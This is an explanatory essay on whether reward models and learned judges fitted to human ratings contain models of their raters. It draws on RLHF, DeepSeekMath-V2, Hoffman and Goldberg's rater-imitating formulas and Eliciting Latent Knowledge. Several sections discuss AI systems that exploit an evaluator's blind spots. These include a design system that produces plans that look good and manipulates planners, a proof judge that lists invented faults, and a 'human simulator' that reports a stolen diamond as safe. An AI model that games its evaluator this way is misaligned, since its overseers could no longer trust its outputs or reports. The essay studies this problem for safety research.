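# Does a judge trained on human ratings contain a model of humans?

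## What is a judge trained on human ratings, and why might it matter that it models people?

A learned judge is a model that scores another AI system's work in place of people. Developers build one by collecting human ratings of some outputs and fitting a model to predict those ratings. They then train the other system to produce work that the judge scores highly. The best-known form of this technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. The technique is useful wherever people can recognise good work more easily than they can write down a rule for it. Some people in AI safety think that advanced systems might be safer the less they know about humans. Using a learned judge is in tension with that view, because the judge replaces human evaluators by learning to predict how they would rate the work.

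Suppose a team wants an AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. The system should model roads, vehicles and travel demand in detail, but model the people who will read the plans as little as possible, because a system that can predict what impresses a planner could produce impressive plans instead of good ones. The team trains this system, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy generates a plan, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring plans more likely.

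Planners could do the scoring. In *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of experts set the weights that a planning system gave to its objectives around two stations, and later reviewed the resulting plan. In the review, 63.2% of respondents named density as one of the plan's strengths, and the same share named its design. The reviewers also considered local identity and other qualities that the numerical objectives did not fully capture, which is a good reason to involve people.

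But the team in the example does not want planners to keep scoring the policy's plans, because the policy would learn a little about planners from each score. So the team asks them to rate a batch of plans once, fits a judge to the ratings, and trains the policy against the judge. After that, the judge does all the scoring, but its scores are still based on what those planners thought.

### From ratings to a trained policy

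The same arrangement already exists for mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model attempt them, and gave a random sample of the attempts to mathematical experts. The experts scored a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. These experts are the raters, the people whose judgements of outputs become training labels.

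Shao and colleagues then built the judge from a language model that had already been trained on a huge body of text and then on worked reasoning in mathematics and code. The pretrained language model underlying a judge like this is called the base model, and the judge starts with whatever that model learned from human writing before any rater was involved. The judge reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and ends with a score. If the expert gave *s* and the judge gives *s′*, the judge receives a training reward of 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, so a judge that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives a reward of 0.5.

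The policy was trained last, starting from a copy of the judge's weights, and its instructions included the rating criteria. Its reward depended mainly on the judge's score for its proofs and, to a lesser extent, on how faithfully it assessed those proofs itself.

A judge can also affect results without further changes to the policy. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs, had the judge analyze each one 64 times, and refined the best. They repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. With this search, and with human experts doing the final marking, the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

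The first version of the judge could earn its reward by matching the expert's score even if it invented the faults it listed, since the reward depended only on the score. So experts rated the judge's written analyses too, and the team trained a second judge on those ratings to check the first. Later the two judges labelled new proofs together, and in the last two rounds of training this replaced human labelling entirely. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert opinion. But by then the experts influenced the score only indirectly, because models were labelling the data used to train other models and only the earliest labels came from people.

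With chat assistants, raters more often compare two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe for turning such comparisons into a reward model, which is a judge that gives each output a single number for use as the reward in training. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that produces a score *r*. They then assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

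P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The formula has no term for who did the rating. Fitting the model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices raters made. Developers can then train a policy on the scores, or sample many answers and keep the one that scores highest.

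In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) report that reward models, which are judges of this kind, agreed with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time in the work published by then. They add that companies usually give raters detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritise, and that fitting one model to many raters combines their conflicting judgments into a single function. They therefore prefer to describe a reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate representation of human values.

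### Checks that need no rater

Sometimes a developer can replace ratings with a computational verifier, which is a check that runs without human judgement. Lambert's examples are a program that extracts the final answer to a sum and compares it with the known answer, and unit tests that run code on known inputs. Lean, a proof assistant, can check proofs. Someone has to write the proof in Lean's formal language, but once it compiles, each step follows from the ones before it, regardless of what mathematicians think of the exposition.

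Transit planning has a similar case. Holliday (2025), in *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design*, trained a policy to build transit networks and scored each network with a formula instead of planners' ratings. The score, where lower is better, is a weighted sum of the average passenger's trip time, the total driving time of the routes and a penalty for broken constraints, such as leaving two districts unconnected. The formula still contains a very small theory of human behaviour. It assumes that every passenger takes the shortest available trip, and it counts each transfer as five extra minutes, partly because passengers must wait for the next vehicle and partly because they dislike changing. These assumptions are explicit, so a critic can read them and argue for a different number. When the team in the example fits a judge to planners' ratings, any assumptions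 of this kind end up spread through the weights of a neural network.

Some learned judges are trained on labels that don't come from people. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of ordinary prose proofs on labels from Lean. A language model wrote each step of a proof in both prose and formal code, and Lean checked the code. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it "incorrect". This gave 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human annotation.

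For comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same small model with the same recipe on PRM800K, a large collection of step labels from human annotators. On their own test set, the Lean-trained judge labelled 74.7% of proofs correctly at every step, against 60.3% for the judge trained on human labels and 48.2% for the untrained model. That test set uses the same labelling method as the Lean training data, which favours the Lean-trained judge, so outside tests are better evidence. The Lean-trained judge scored higher on three of the four outside tests and lower on the fourth, by 74.9 to 83.0. A judge of prose proofs can therefore do well without human ratings. This one was still influenced by humans, because its base model had learned from human text, and a second language model, not Lean, decided which failures were real mathematical errors and which were slips in the formal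 code.

### The 2019 argument for caution

The wish to keep knowledge of people out of an AI system comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published in 2019. Kumar then worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. They observed that almost all practical proposals for making AGI safe relied on people's approval, choices or behaviour to learn what they want, and they asked for more work on approaches that do not.

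Their broad definition of a human model covers models of human values that learn from what people say, choose or approve of, as well as attempts to imitate other parts of human thinking. They say human models capture the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available, rather than people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection. Their example is "a highly accurate ML model of human yes/no approval" over descriptions of outcomes.

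In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, a team runs its AGI on data from invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. They argue that whether the team should trust these designs depends on how it built the system. If the system has information about transit but little about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no other way to make it look good. If the system also has a model of human approval, the design may look good because the system can predict what looks good to people. This is why they worry about less independent audits. The system's outputs and the human check on them share information, so passing the check proves less. They compare the system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers.

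They concede that leaving human models out does not remove the problem, because a team that keeps rejecting bad-looking designs and debugging the system will, over many rounds, tend to end up with a system that fools the team. They expect this slower pressure to be weaker than optimisation against a human model inside the system.

The next three risks come from mistakes in building the system.

- Wrongly encoded values. Suppose an error leaves the system pursuing some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that objective be something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something close to human preferences, where a flipped sign could mean pursuing exactly what people most want to avoid.
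- Manipulation. A good psychological model of people helps a system to predict their mistakes, find the loopholes they overlook and hide what it is doing.
- Threats. If a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, an outsider can extort concessions from it by threatening those values.

Two more risks arise only if a model of people comes to resemble a person. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation, and a model of a human might share whatever makes humans matter morally. Unexpected agents are parts of a system that start to pursue goals of their own. People pursue goals, so a system built to predict them may be more likely to contain such parts, although Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

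They did not regard any of this as decisive. They admitted that it is unclear how to make good use of a system with no human model, and that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. They advised that a project should probably decide early whether to model humans at all, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good.

### Where a distilled judge falls

Kumar and Garrabrant also suggested that existing methods that rely on human feedback might still work without human models if developers replaced the person giving the feedback with a "purely algorithmic, independent system". Lean fits that description well, and Holliday's formula nearly does. A distilled judge, which developers train on raters' labels and use in the raters' place, fits only half of it. It is an algorithm that runs with nobody present, but it is hardly independent of human judgement,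 because its training labels came from people.

It doesn't fall neatly on the other side either. A judge that predicts whether planners would approve a transit plan is very close to the 2019 example of a human model, restricted to one kind of outcome. But some of the listed dangers seem to require more. To manipulate a planner, a system would probably need information about what the planner overlooks and how the planner would react to different moves, and a function from plans to scores may contain neither. The ratings also may not mainly reflect the raters. DeepSeek's experts were marking proofs, and to the extent that they marked correctly, their scores carry much the same information as a proof checker's verdict.

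The 2019 argument is about the AGI's own knowledge. In the transit example, the AGI is the policy, and the judge is a separate model that the team could delete after training. In DeepSeek's system, however, the policy started as a copy of the judge.

The question has two parts. The first is how much of what the judge contains is about people rather than transit or proofs, and whether the part about people came from the ratings or was already in the base model. The second is what the policy learns from the judge, given that in the simplest case it receives only a score. The first answer may not determine the second. A judge might contain a good deal of information about planners and pass on very little of it, or it might represent no one in particular and still push a policy towards plans that mislead planners.

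## What would make a judge a model of a person?

The phrase "human model" covers at least four properties, and a judge can have some of them without the others. Suppose the transit team has fitted its judge to the planners' ratings. The team could run four tests to find out whether it has also built a model of the planners.

- Target. Does the judge predict how people respond? The team can show new plans to both the planners and the judge, and see how well the scores agree.
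- Structure. Does some separable part of the judge stand for what a person believes, attends to or gets wrong? One pattern of activity in the network might stand for a plan's cost, and another for whether a planner would notice the cost.
- Use. Can another system, or another part of the same one, ask how a person would react to different actions? A policy could then compare putting the cost on the first page with burying it in an appendix, and choose whichever the planners would approve.
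- Origin. Do the judge's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, carry information about people? The team could have different planners rate the same plans and fit the judge again. If the scores change by more than they do between repeated training runs, the first judge carried information about the first group of planners.

For a judge built on a language model, the origin test also covers everyone whose writing went into pretraining.

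The 2019 argument for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* relies on different tests at different points. Its approval predictor only has to pass the target test, but Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation concerns structure and use.

An implicit human model passes the target test even though no separable part of it represents a person. An explicit human model also passes the structure and use tests because it contains a usable representation of a person.

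### Implicit and explicit information

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long debated this distinction. In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh gives the example of the cube root of 125. It is 5, but the phrase "the cube root of 125" is not explicitly about 5, and someone has to calculate to get from the phrase to the number. Kirsh describes computation in general as making implicit information explicit.

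By that standard, a trained judge may hold a lot of implicit information about its raters. No parameter in the transit judge is labeled "planners dislike long reports", but the team could write a short and a long version of a thousand reports, score all two thousand, and measure how much the extra length lowers the score. This would make explicit what the judge already contained.

*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) contrasts two views of when a system represents something explicitly. On the classical view, which Steiner attributes to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, it does so only if a distinct physical unit carries that content by its form, roughly as a printed word does. On the procedural view, explicitness depends on how easily the system can access and use the information. Kirsh leans towards the procedural view but still seems to require some distinct structure.

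Kirsh listed four properties of printed words: they have a definite place on the page, keep their meaning when moved to another sentence, mean something determinate, and are available at once to anyone who reads the language. He doubted that mental representations share all four. Neural networks strengthen this doubt, because the same units often help represent many things at once. Andy Clark, who also supports the procedural view, therefore relies on availability. He counts information as more explicit the more easily, and in the more ways, the system can use it.

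Steiner thinks the procedural view goes too far. One module of the brain might use information that no other part can reach, and that information would not count as explicit even while the module was using it. Steiner's own definition still requires a distinct structure, but less strictly. A system explicitly represents something at a given moment if it contains a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure can be spread over many units and share them with other representations, as long as it does not coincide completely with another one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also takes a middle position, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

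This dispute matters for judges because it is roughly a dispute between the structure test and the use test, which can give different results. Suppose a reward model contains a pattern of activity that stands for "the rater will miss this error" and uses it only to raise the score. The reward model passes the structure test, but no outside system can query the pattern directly. A language model told to answer as a city planner is the reverse case. It will answer many questions about how a planner would react, whether or not anyone can find a distinct structure inside it that stands for a planner.

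Information can also influence a system without being explicit. Steiner points out that a network's connection weights can affect what the network does even though they store many contents on top of one another. A judge may mark down every long report without having an identifiable representation of planners' impatience.

However, we risk reading too much into behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes someone saying of a chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program never constructs a representation of that goal. The remark might mean only that the program plays as if it had the goal. It might also mean that information about early queen moves is built into how the program works and helps explain its play.

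Judges can differ in the same way. A rule that favours short reports and happens to agree with planners only behaves as if it modelled them. If a judge learned from planners' ratings to favour short reports, the planners' taste is part of the reason for its scores. Both would pass the target test on the same set of reports, so the origin test is needed to tell them apart.

In two phrases from the safety literature, "implicit" means something else. The passage on "Implicit Human Models" in *Thoughts on Human Models* is about traces of human purposes in a task. For example, a transit network is for people to use, so it is hard even to state the design problem without saying something about them. Those traces are part of the task, whichever system works on it.

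The other phrase is "implicit reward model". It comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The reward for an answer *y* can then be read off the policy's own probabilities:

reward = β · log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)).

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the trained policy gives to the answer, π₀(*y*) is the probability that the model gave to it before this training, and β is a constant. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so an answer gets a higher reward the more training has raised its probability relative to the alternatives. The reward can be computed from these probabilities, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the policy represents a person.

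### Formulas that imitate experts

Psychologists were fitting very simple judges to experts' ratings by the 1950s. They wanted to know how a clinician turns a file of information about a patient into a single judgement. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, reduced each case to a short list of numbers, collected one person's ratings of many cases, and looked for the weighted sum that best reproduced them:

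*J* = *A*₁*X*₁ + *A*₂*X*₂ + … + *A*ₖ*X*ₖ.

*J* is the predicted rating, each *X* is a number describing the case, and each *A* is the weight on that number. Like a reward model, the formula predicts ratings, but for a single rater and with only a few parameters.

Two of Hoffman's raters judged the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The best weighted sum of that information correlated .948 with rater 15's ratings and .829 with rater 18's. Both rated the same profiles again several days later, and neither agreed perfectly with their own earlier ratings. Once Hoffman allowed for this inconsistency, the weighted sum accounted for practically everything systematic in rater 15's judgements, but left about 18% of the variation in rater 18's unexplained.

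Hoffman also asked the raters to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had mattered to them. Rater 18's points closely matched the relative importance Hoffman calculated from the formula. Rater 15's points matched less well, even though the formula predicted rater 15's ratings almost perfectly. So a formula can predict someone's ratings well without matching that person's own account of how they made them.

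Hoffman argues more generally that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. For example, the formulas *J* = *X* + *Y* and *J* = √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*) describe different calculations, but they always give the same answer for positive scores because the expression under the root is (*X* + *Y*)². No number of ratings could show which calculation a person was doing.

Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystal structures differ. The chemical formula is correct and useful for predicting some things, but it is incomplete. A formula that reproduces a rater's scores is incomplete in the same way, and nobody can tell from the scores alone how accurately it represents the process behind them.

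The same paper describes a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. The psychologist reported looking for patterns, with some scores mattering only in pairs and middling scores counting for little. A formula based on this description, which included products of scores and gave extra weight to extreme ones, had a correlation of .88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with .91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but warned against generalising from one person. By Hoffman's own argument, the weighted sum's better fit does not show that the psychologist was adding up scores.

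Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula that imitates an expert well could also do the expert's job. The study used 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists saw each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then checked the psychologists and their formulas against those diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis.

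For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it imitated, but the differences were small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated .31. The highest correlations were .39 for a psychologist and .43 for a formula. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

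An imitation can beat the original because it is perfectly consistent. People get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on another day. But a weighted sum also throws away any sound judgement that it cannot express. Goldberg used a formula to separate these effects:

accuracy of the person = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

accuracy of the formula = *G* · *R*ₑ.

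*R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the person's ratings. *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. *C* is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the sums don't predict, so it is positive when the person sees something real that the weighted sums leave out.

For the typical psychologist, *G* was .68 and *R*ₑ was .46, and their product, .31, is the formula's accuracy. The psychologist's *R*ₛ was .77, and departing from the weighted sum lowered accuracy by about .07. Some of those departures were right and recovered about .05, so the psychologist was still slightly less accurate than the formula.

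Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than imitation, reaching .35. A formula fitted to that average reached only .33, since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A reward model is closer to this second formula, because developers usually fit it to many raters. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that fitting one formula to several people reduces the effect of individual quirks and lapses of attention, but the formula will still copy any misconception the raters share about a piece of evidence.

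Goldberg also reports an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which the correct answers were known. People learned to judge shapes by a rule that combined size, shape and colour in a way that was far from a simple sum. By the end, one person's answers had a correlation of .84 with the correct ones. A weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached .89, so it was more accurate than the person even though it was certainly the wrong kind of formula for the task.

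These studies undermine any inference from passing the target test to passing the structure test. A system can predict someone's ratings well, and even improve on them, without representing that person's beliefs or attention. Hoffman and Goldberg worked with a dozen or so numbers, and a large language model has room for much more. It may well contain a detailed representation of a rater, but predicting ratings accurately would be poor evidence that it does.

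### Five systems

The table applies the tests to five kinds of system. "Open" means that answering requires evidence beyond the system's description.

| System | Target: does it predict human responses? | Structure: does a part of it stand for a person? | Use: can something ask it about reactions to different actions? | Origin: do its parameters carry information about people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
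| A length rule that happens to match ratings | Yes, while the match lasts | No | No, except about length | No |
| A linear formula fitted to ratings | Yes | Good fit does not show it | Only about the features in the formula | Yes |
| A scalar reward model built on a language model | Yes, imperfectly | Open | Yes for outputs, open for other actions | Yes, but the amount is open |
| A judge that writes out what the user would want | Yes, if its verdicts match people's | Open | Open | Yes |
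| A policy that plans around its evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator is a person or imitates one | Open | Yes, by definition | Open |

A programmer who has never met a transit planner could write a rule that deducts a point for every page, and planners might happen to agree with its scores. If the planners changed their minds, the rule would stay the same. It would be odd to call this rule a model of a person, but a definition based only on accurate prediction would include it.

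Formulas like this can be respectable. Dawes's later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, discusses using one with equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police. Equal weights contain no information about how any particular officer would rank the bullets, although someone still has to choose what goes into the formula.

If origin alone were the test, too many things would count as models of people. A spelling checker's word list contains information about how people write, and Holliday's five-minute penalty for changing buses contains some information about what passengers dislike, but neither helps much in predicting what an evaluator will approve.

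Hoffman's results are the reason not to read the linear formula's weights as a list of what the rater paid attention to. The formula can predict how a rating would change if one of the listed scores went up, but not how flattery or a hidden page would affect the rating unless those are among the *X*s.

A scalar reward model has no such list. It accepts any text, so a policy can compare the scores of a flattering report and a plain one, which is a real step towards passing the use test. But the model returns only a single number for a finished output, and a high score could mean either that the plan is good or that planners would miss its flaws. To find out which flaws planners miss, a system would need to run many comparisons and know from another source which plans were actually bad. Whether the reward model internally separates a plan's quality from a planner's impression of it is an empirical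 question about the network.

If a judge writes a paragraph about what the user probably wants before giving a score, the score may not depend on that paragraph, even though it looks like an explicit human model that anyone can find, read and edit. The counselling psychologist's account of their own method produced a worse prediction than a plain sum, and the first version of DeepSeek's proof judge could earn its full reward even when it listed invented faults.

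The team can check by editing the paragraph, for example by replacing "the user wants a short answer" with "the user wants every step". If the scores stay the same, the paragraph doesn't determine them. If the scores change in the right direction, that is good evidence that the paragraph works as a representation of the user. That result would also count towards the use test, because the team could write in different beliefs or wishes and see how the verdict changes.

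A policy that plans around its evaluator passes the use test by definition, since planning here means comparing actions by how the evaluator would respond. A policy that has only learned habits that score well does not pass, even if its outputs look the same. The planning policy may predict only a score, or it may represent who will read the report and what they are likely to overlook. If its evaluator is a test suite, planning requires knowledge of the tests rather than of a person. Even when the evaluator is a person, the details about them may come from the policy's prompt and need not be in its parameters.

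## Does fitting to ratings capture the thing judged or the person judging?

Training a judge on people's ratings rewards it for predicting how those people will rate. If raters approve good work and nothing else, a judge that predicts their ratings will also recognise good work. But the best-fitting judge also copies any mistakes the raters make consistently. The mathematics of training shows where this happens and how much a judge can learn about its raters from the labels alone.

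### What the training estimates

Most reward models for chat assistants use the Bradley-Terry model, the formula given earlier for comparing two answers. It applies the logistic function to the score difference *r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*) to get the chance that a rater prefers *A* to *B*. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts from the standard derivation of this formula. Each rater attaches some value to each answer. When the rater chooses, a random error shifts each value up or down, and the rater picks whichever answer then has the higher value. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking *A* is exactly the logistic function above, applied to the difference in value. So the formula is already a simple theory of how people choose, in which all their errors are random.

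To fit the scores, developers minimise the log loss. Suppose the judge gives probability *q* to a rater choosing *A*. The loss is −log *q* if the rater does choose *A*, and −log(1 − *q*) if the rater chooses *B*. When a share *p* of raters choose *A*, the average loss is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

Its slope is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. The best possible judge therefore outputs *p*, the share of raters who would choose *A*, and its score difference is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

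Suppose 73 out of 100 planners prefer transit plan *A* to plan *B*. A judge that gives *A* a 73% chance has an average loss of 0.58. If *A* really is the better plan, a judge that gives it 99% for that reason has a loss of 1.25. If *B* is better and the planners were swayed by attractive maps, a judge that discounts the maps and gives *A* only 10% has a loss of 1.71. In both cases, training pushes the judge back towards 73%.

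Log loss trains a judge to predict whatever produced its labels. If the labels came from a proof checker, the calculation would be the same, and the fitted judge would estimate how likely the checker is to accept a proof. A judge fitted to human ratings therefore predicts how people rate, and it measures quality only to the extent that the raters do. In the terms used earlier, it passes the target test by design.

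### Thirty labels out of a thousand

The next example separates the two things a judge might learn. Raters approve a program if it passes two simple tests. Of the 1,000 programs they look at, 600 pass both tests. Of those, 570 are correct and 30 contain bugs that the tests don't catch. The 400 programs that fail a test are all wrong. The raters therefore approve 30 of the 430 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 7%.

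Training on these labels could produce a correctness judge, which approves exactly the correct programs, or a two-test judge, which approves exactly the programs that pass both tests. The developers want the correctness judge, but its verdicts differ from 30 of the labels, while the two-test judge's verdicts match all of them.

The two judges give the same verdicts on the other 970 programs, so those labels cannot favour either one. The judge learns about the raters, in particular that they stop after two tests, from the 30 labels on buggy programs.

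We can measure the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds of one explanation over another. The two-test judge can predict every label with certainty. The correctness judge does best by predicting approval for every correct program and a 7% chance of approval for every wrong one. Over the 1,000 labels, its fit is worse by about 157 bits. If training strictly traded fit against simplicity, it would produce the correctness judge only if that judge took at least 157 fewer bits to describe, which is about 20 characters of plain text. Real training doesn't count bits like this, but the figure shows how strongly a few labels can favor one explanation over another.

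A small sample can hide the difference. If the raters label only 20 of these programs, chosen at random, there is a 54% chance that the sample includes none of the 30, in which case both judges fit the labels perfectly. With 100 programs, the chance is about 4%.

Noise hides the difference more gradually. Suppose raters sometimes press the wrong button, equally often on every kind of program. The table shows the expected average results over the 1,000 programs if each judge allows for the noise as well as possible.

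| Labels flipped at random | Labels the two-test judge gets wrong | Labels the correctness judge gets wrong | Evidence for the two-test judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 157 bits |
| 10% | 100 | 124 | 67 bits |
| 30% | 300 | 312 | 14 bits |

With 30% noise and only 100 labels, the evidence falls to little more than one bit.

Preference data for chat assistants can also be hard to predict. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between assistant answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74 at separating chosen answers from rejected ones. Adding four simple measurements, such as an answer's length and toxicity, raised the best result to 0.84, so the labels don't fully explain the low scores. Whatever the cause, a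 judge that makes this many errors could easily miss a habit that affects 3% of the labels.

More data reverses this, because a consistent habit remains detectable as random noise averages out. The evidence grows in proportion to the number of labels, so a million labels with 30% noise would favour the two-test judge by about 14,000 bits.

Even so, the two-test judge is a poor example of a model of a person. It predicts the raters' judgments perfectly and uses their procedure, but everything it computes is about programs. It doesn't need to represent a rater who believes a program is correct.

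### Translators and simulators

The developers could try to avoid the problem by checking the 30 buggy programs more carefully. If they correct those labels, the correctness judge fits better. But they can only correct labels for bugs they can find. If they instead drop the 30 programs as doubtful, every remaining label is correct and both judges fit all of them. The remaining data no longer favor a judge that stops at two tests, but they don't rule it out. The judges would still differ on the next program that passes both tests and has a hidden bug.

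Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a general form of this ambiguity in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

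A reporter could do well on those cases in two ways. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted video would believe. If people labelled every training case correctly, the two reporters have the same loss. But if a thief steals the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people made mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits better than the translator, for the same reason that the two-test judge fits better than the correctness judge.

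A human simulator would be an explicit human model. Christiano and colleagues represent a person's understanding as a network of linked beliefs about things such as the robber, the camera and the diamond, with a procedure for updating them. The simulator contains both the network and the procedure. Another system could give it any video and find out what a person would conclude and what they would miss. The simulator therefore passes both the structure test and the use test.

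This design is idealised, however. A real judge could give the same answers as a simulator, including the same errors, without any part that represents a person. It might have learned a human way of reasoning about diamonds and cameras and use it to reach its own verdicts.

### When each is easier to learn

If the labels don't distinguish a translator from a simulator, the result depends on which is easier to learn, and that depends partly on how much each has to contain. The simulator needs a whole model of human belief, even to answer a single question. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary that maps each human concept to something in the predictor. When the predictor is small and its concepts are close to ours, the translator should be simpler.

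But the simulator's size depends only on the human, while the translator can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that works entirely in low-level physics and a reporter that has to output how many people are in the room. The translator must then connect fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and so on up to people. At some point, imitating a human watching the video becomes simpler.

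The translator can need less computing time than the simulator, because it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. This advantage may disappear if the training questions are easy to reason through. The simulator might also be able to reuse some of the predictor's computation, since a system that predicts the world well probably predicts people too.

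For ordinary judges, I would expect the balance to vary from task to task.

If raters approve any program that passes two particular tests, a judge trained on their ratings could easily learn that shortcut, because it is a much shorter rule than checking whether the program meets its specification. In simple arithmetic, the right answer is easier to compute than a tired rater's mistakes, so the judge could more easily learn to check the answer than to reproduce the mistakes.

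Better labels can rule out some simulators of human raters, but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider asking one person to operate the vault and try to fool the others, then using the operator's account as the label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is right where the observer's would be wrong, so it counts against a simulator of the observer. A simulator of a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would still fit the labels and would fail only when the system found a flaw that no person would think of.

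Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They call a system an "evaluation simulator" if it gives whatever answer its evaluator, human or not, would believe. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that scores as well as possible in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere.

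The result for perfect labels shows that training could produce a simulator, but not that this is likely. It applies to training methods that have no bias towards any of the systems that do equally well on the training cases. Actual training does favour some of these systems over others. The theorem shows that any protection against learning a simulator has to come from that bias, because correct labels alone cannot rule one out.

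*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then instructing it in deployment to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. If this works, the model's answers could be better than any rater's. The training would also encourage the model to learn how judgements change with the quality of the evaluator, which is closer to an explicit model of evaluators than what it needs to fit a single set of labels.

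### Preferences and mistakes look the same in ratings

In the program example, 30 of the labels are described as mistakes, but nothing in the labels identifies them as such. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is a general problem. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

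For any behaviour and any *R*, some planner connects them. In the extreme case, the planner ignores *R* and produces the observed behaviour regardless. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of preferences. The raters in the example might:

- want correct programs, and check them carelessly;
- want programs that pass two tests, and check them perfectly;
- want programs that fail a test, and get every decision backwards.

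All of these explanations predict the 1,000 labels and every other label these raters would ever give, so more ratings would not help distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Hoffman made a similar point about paramorphic formulas, which can predict ratings without revealing the process behind them.

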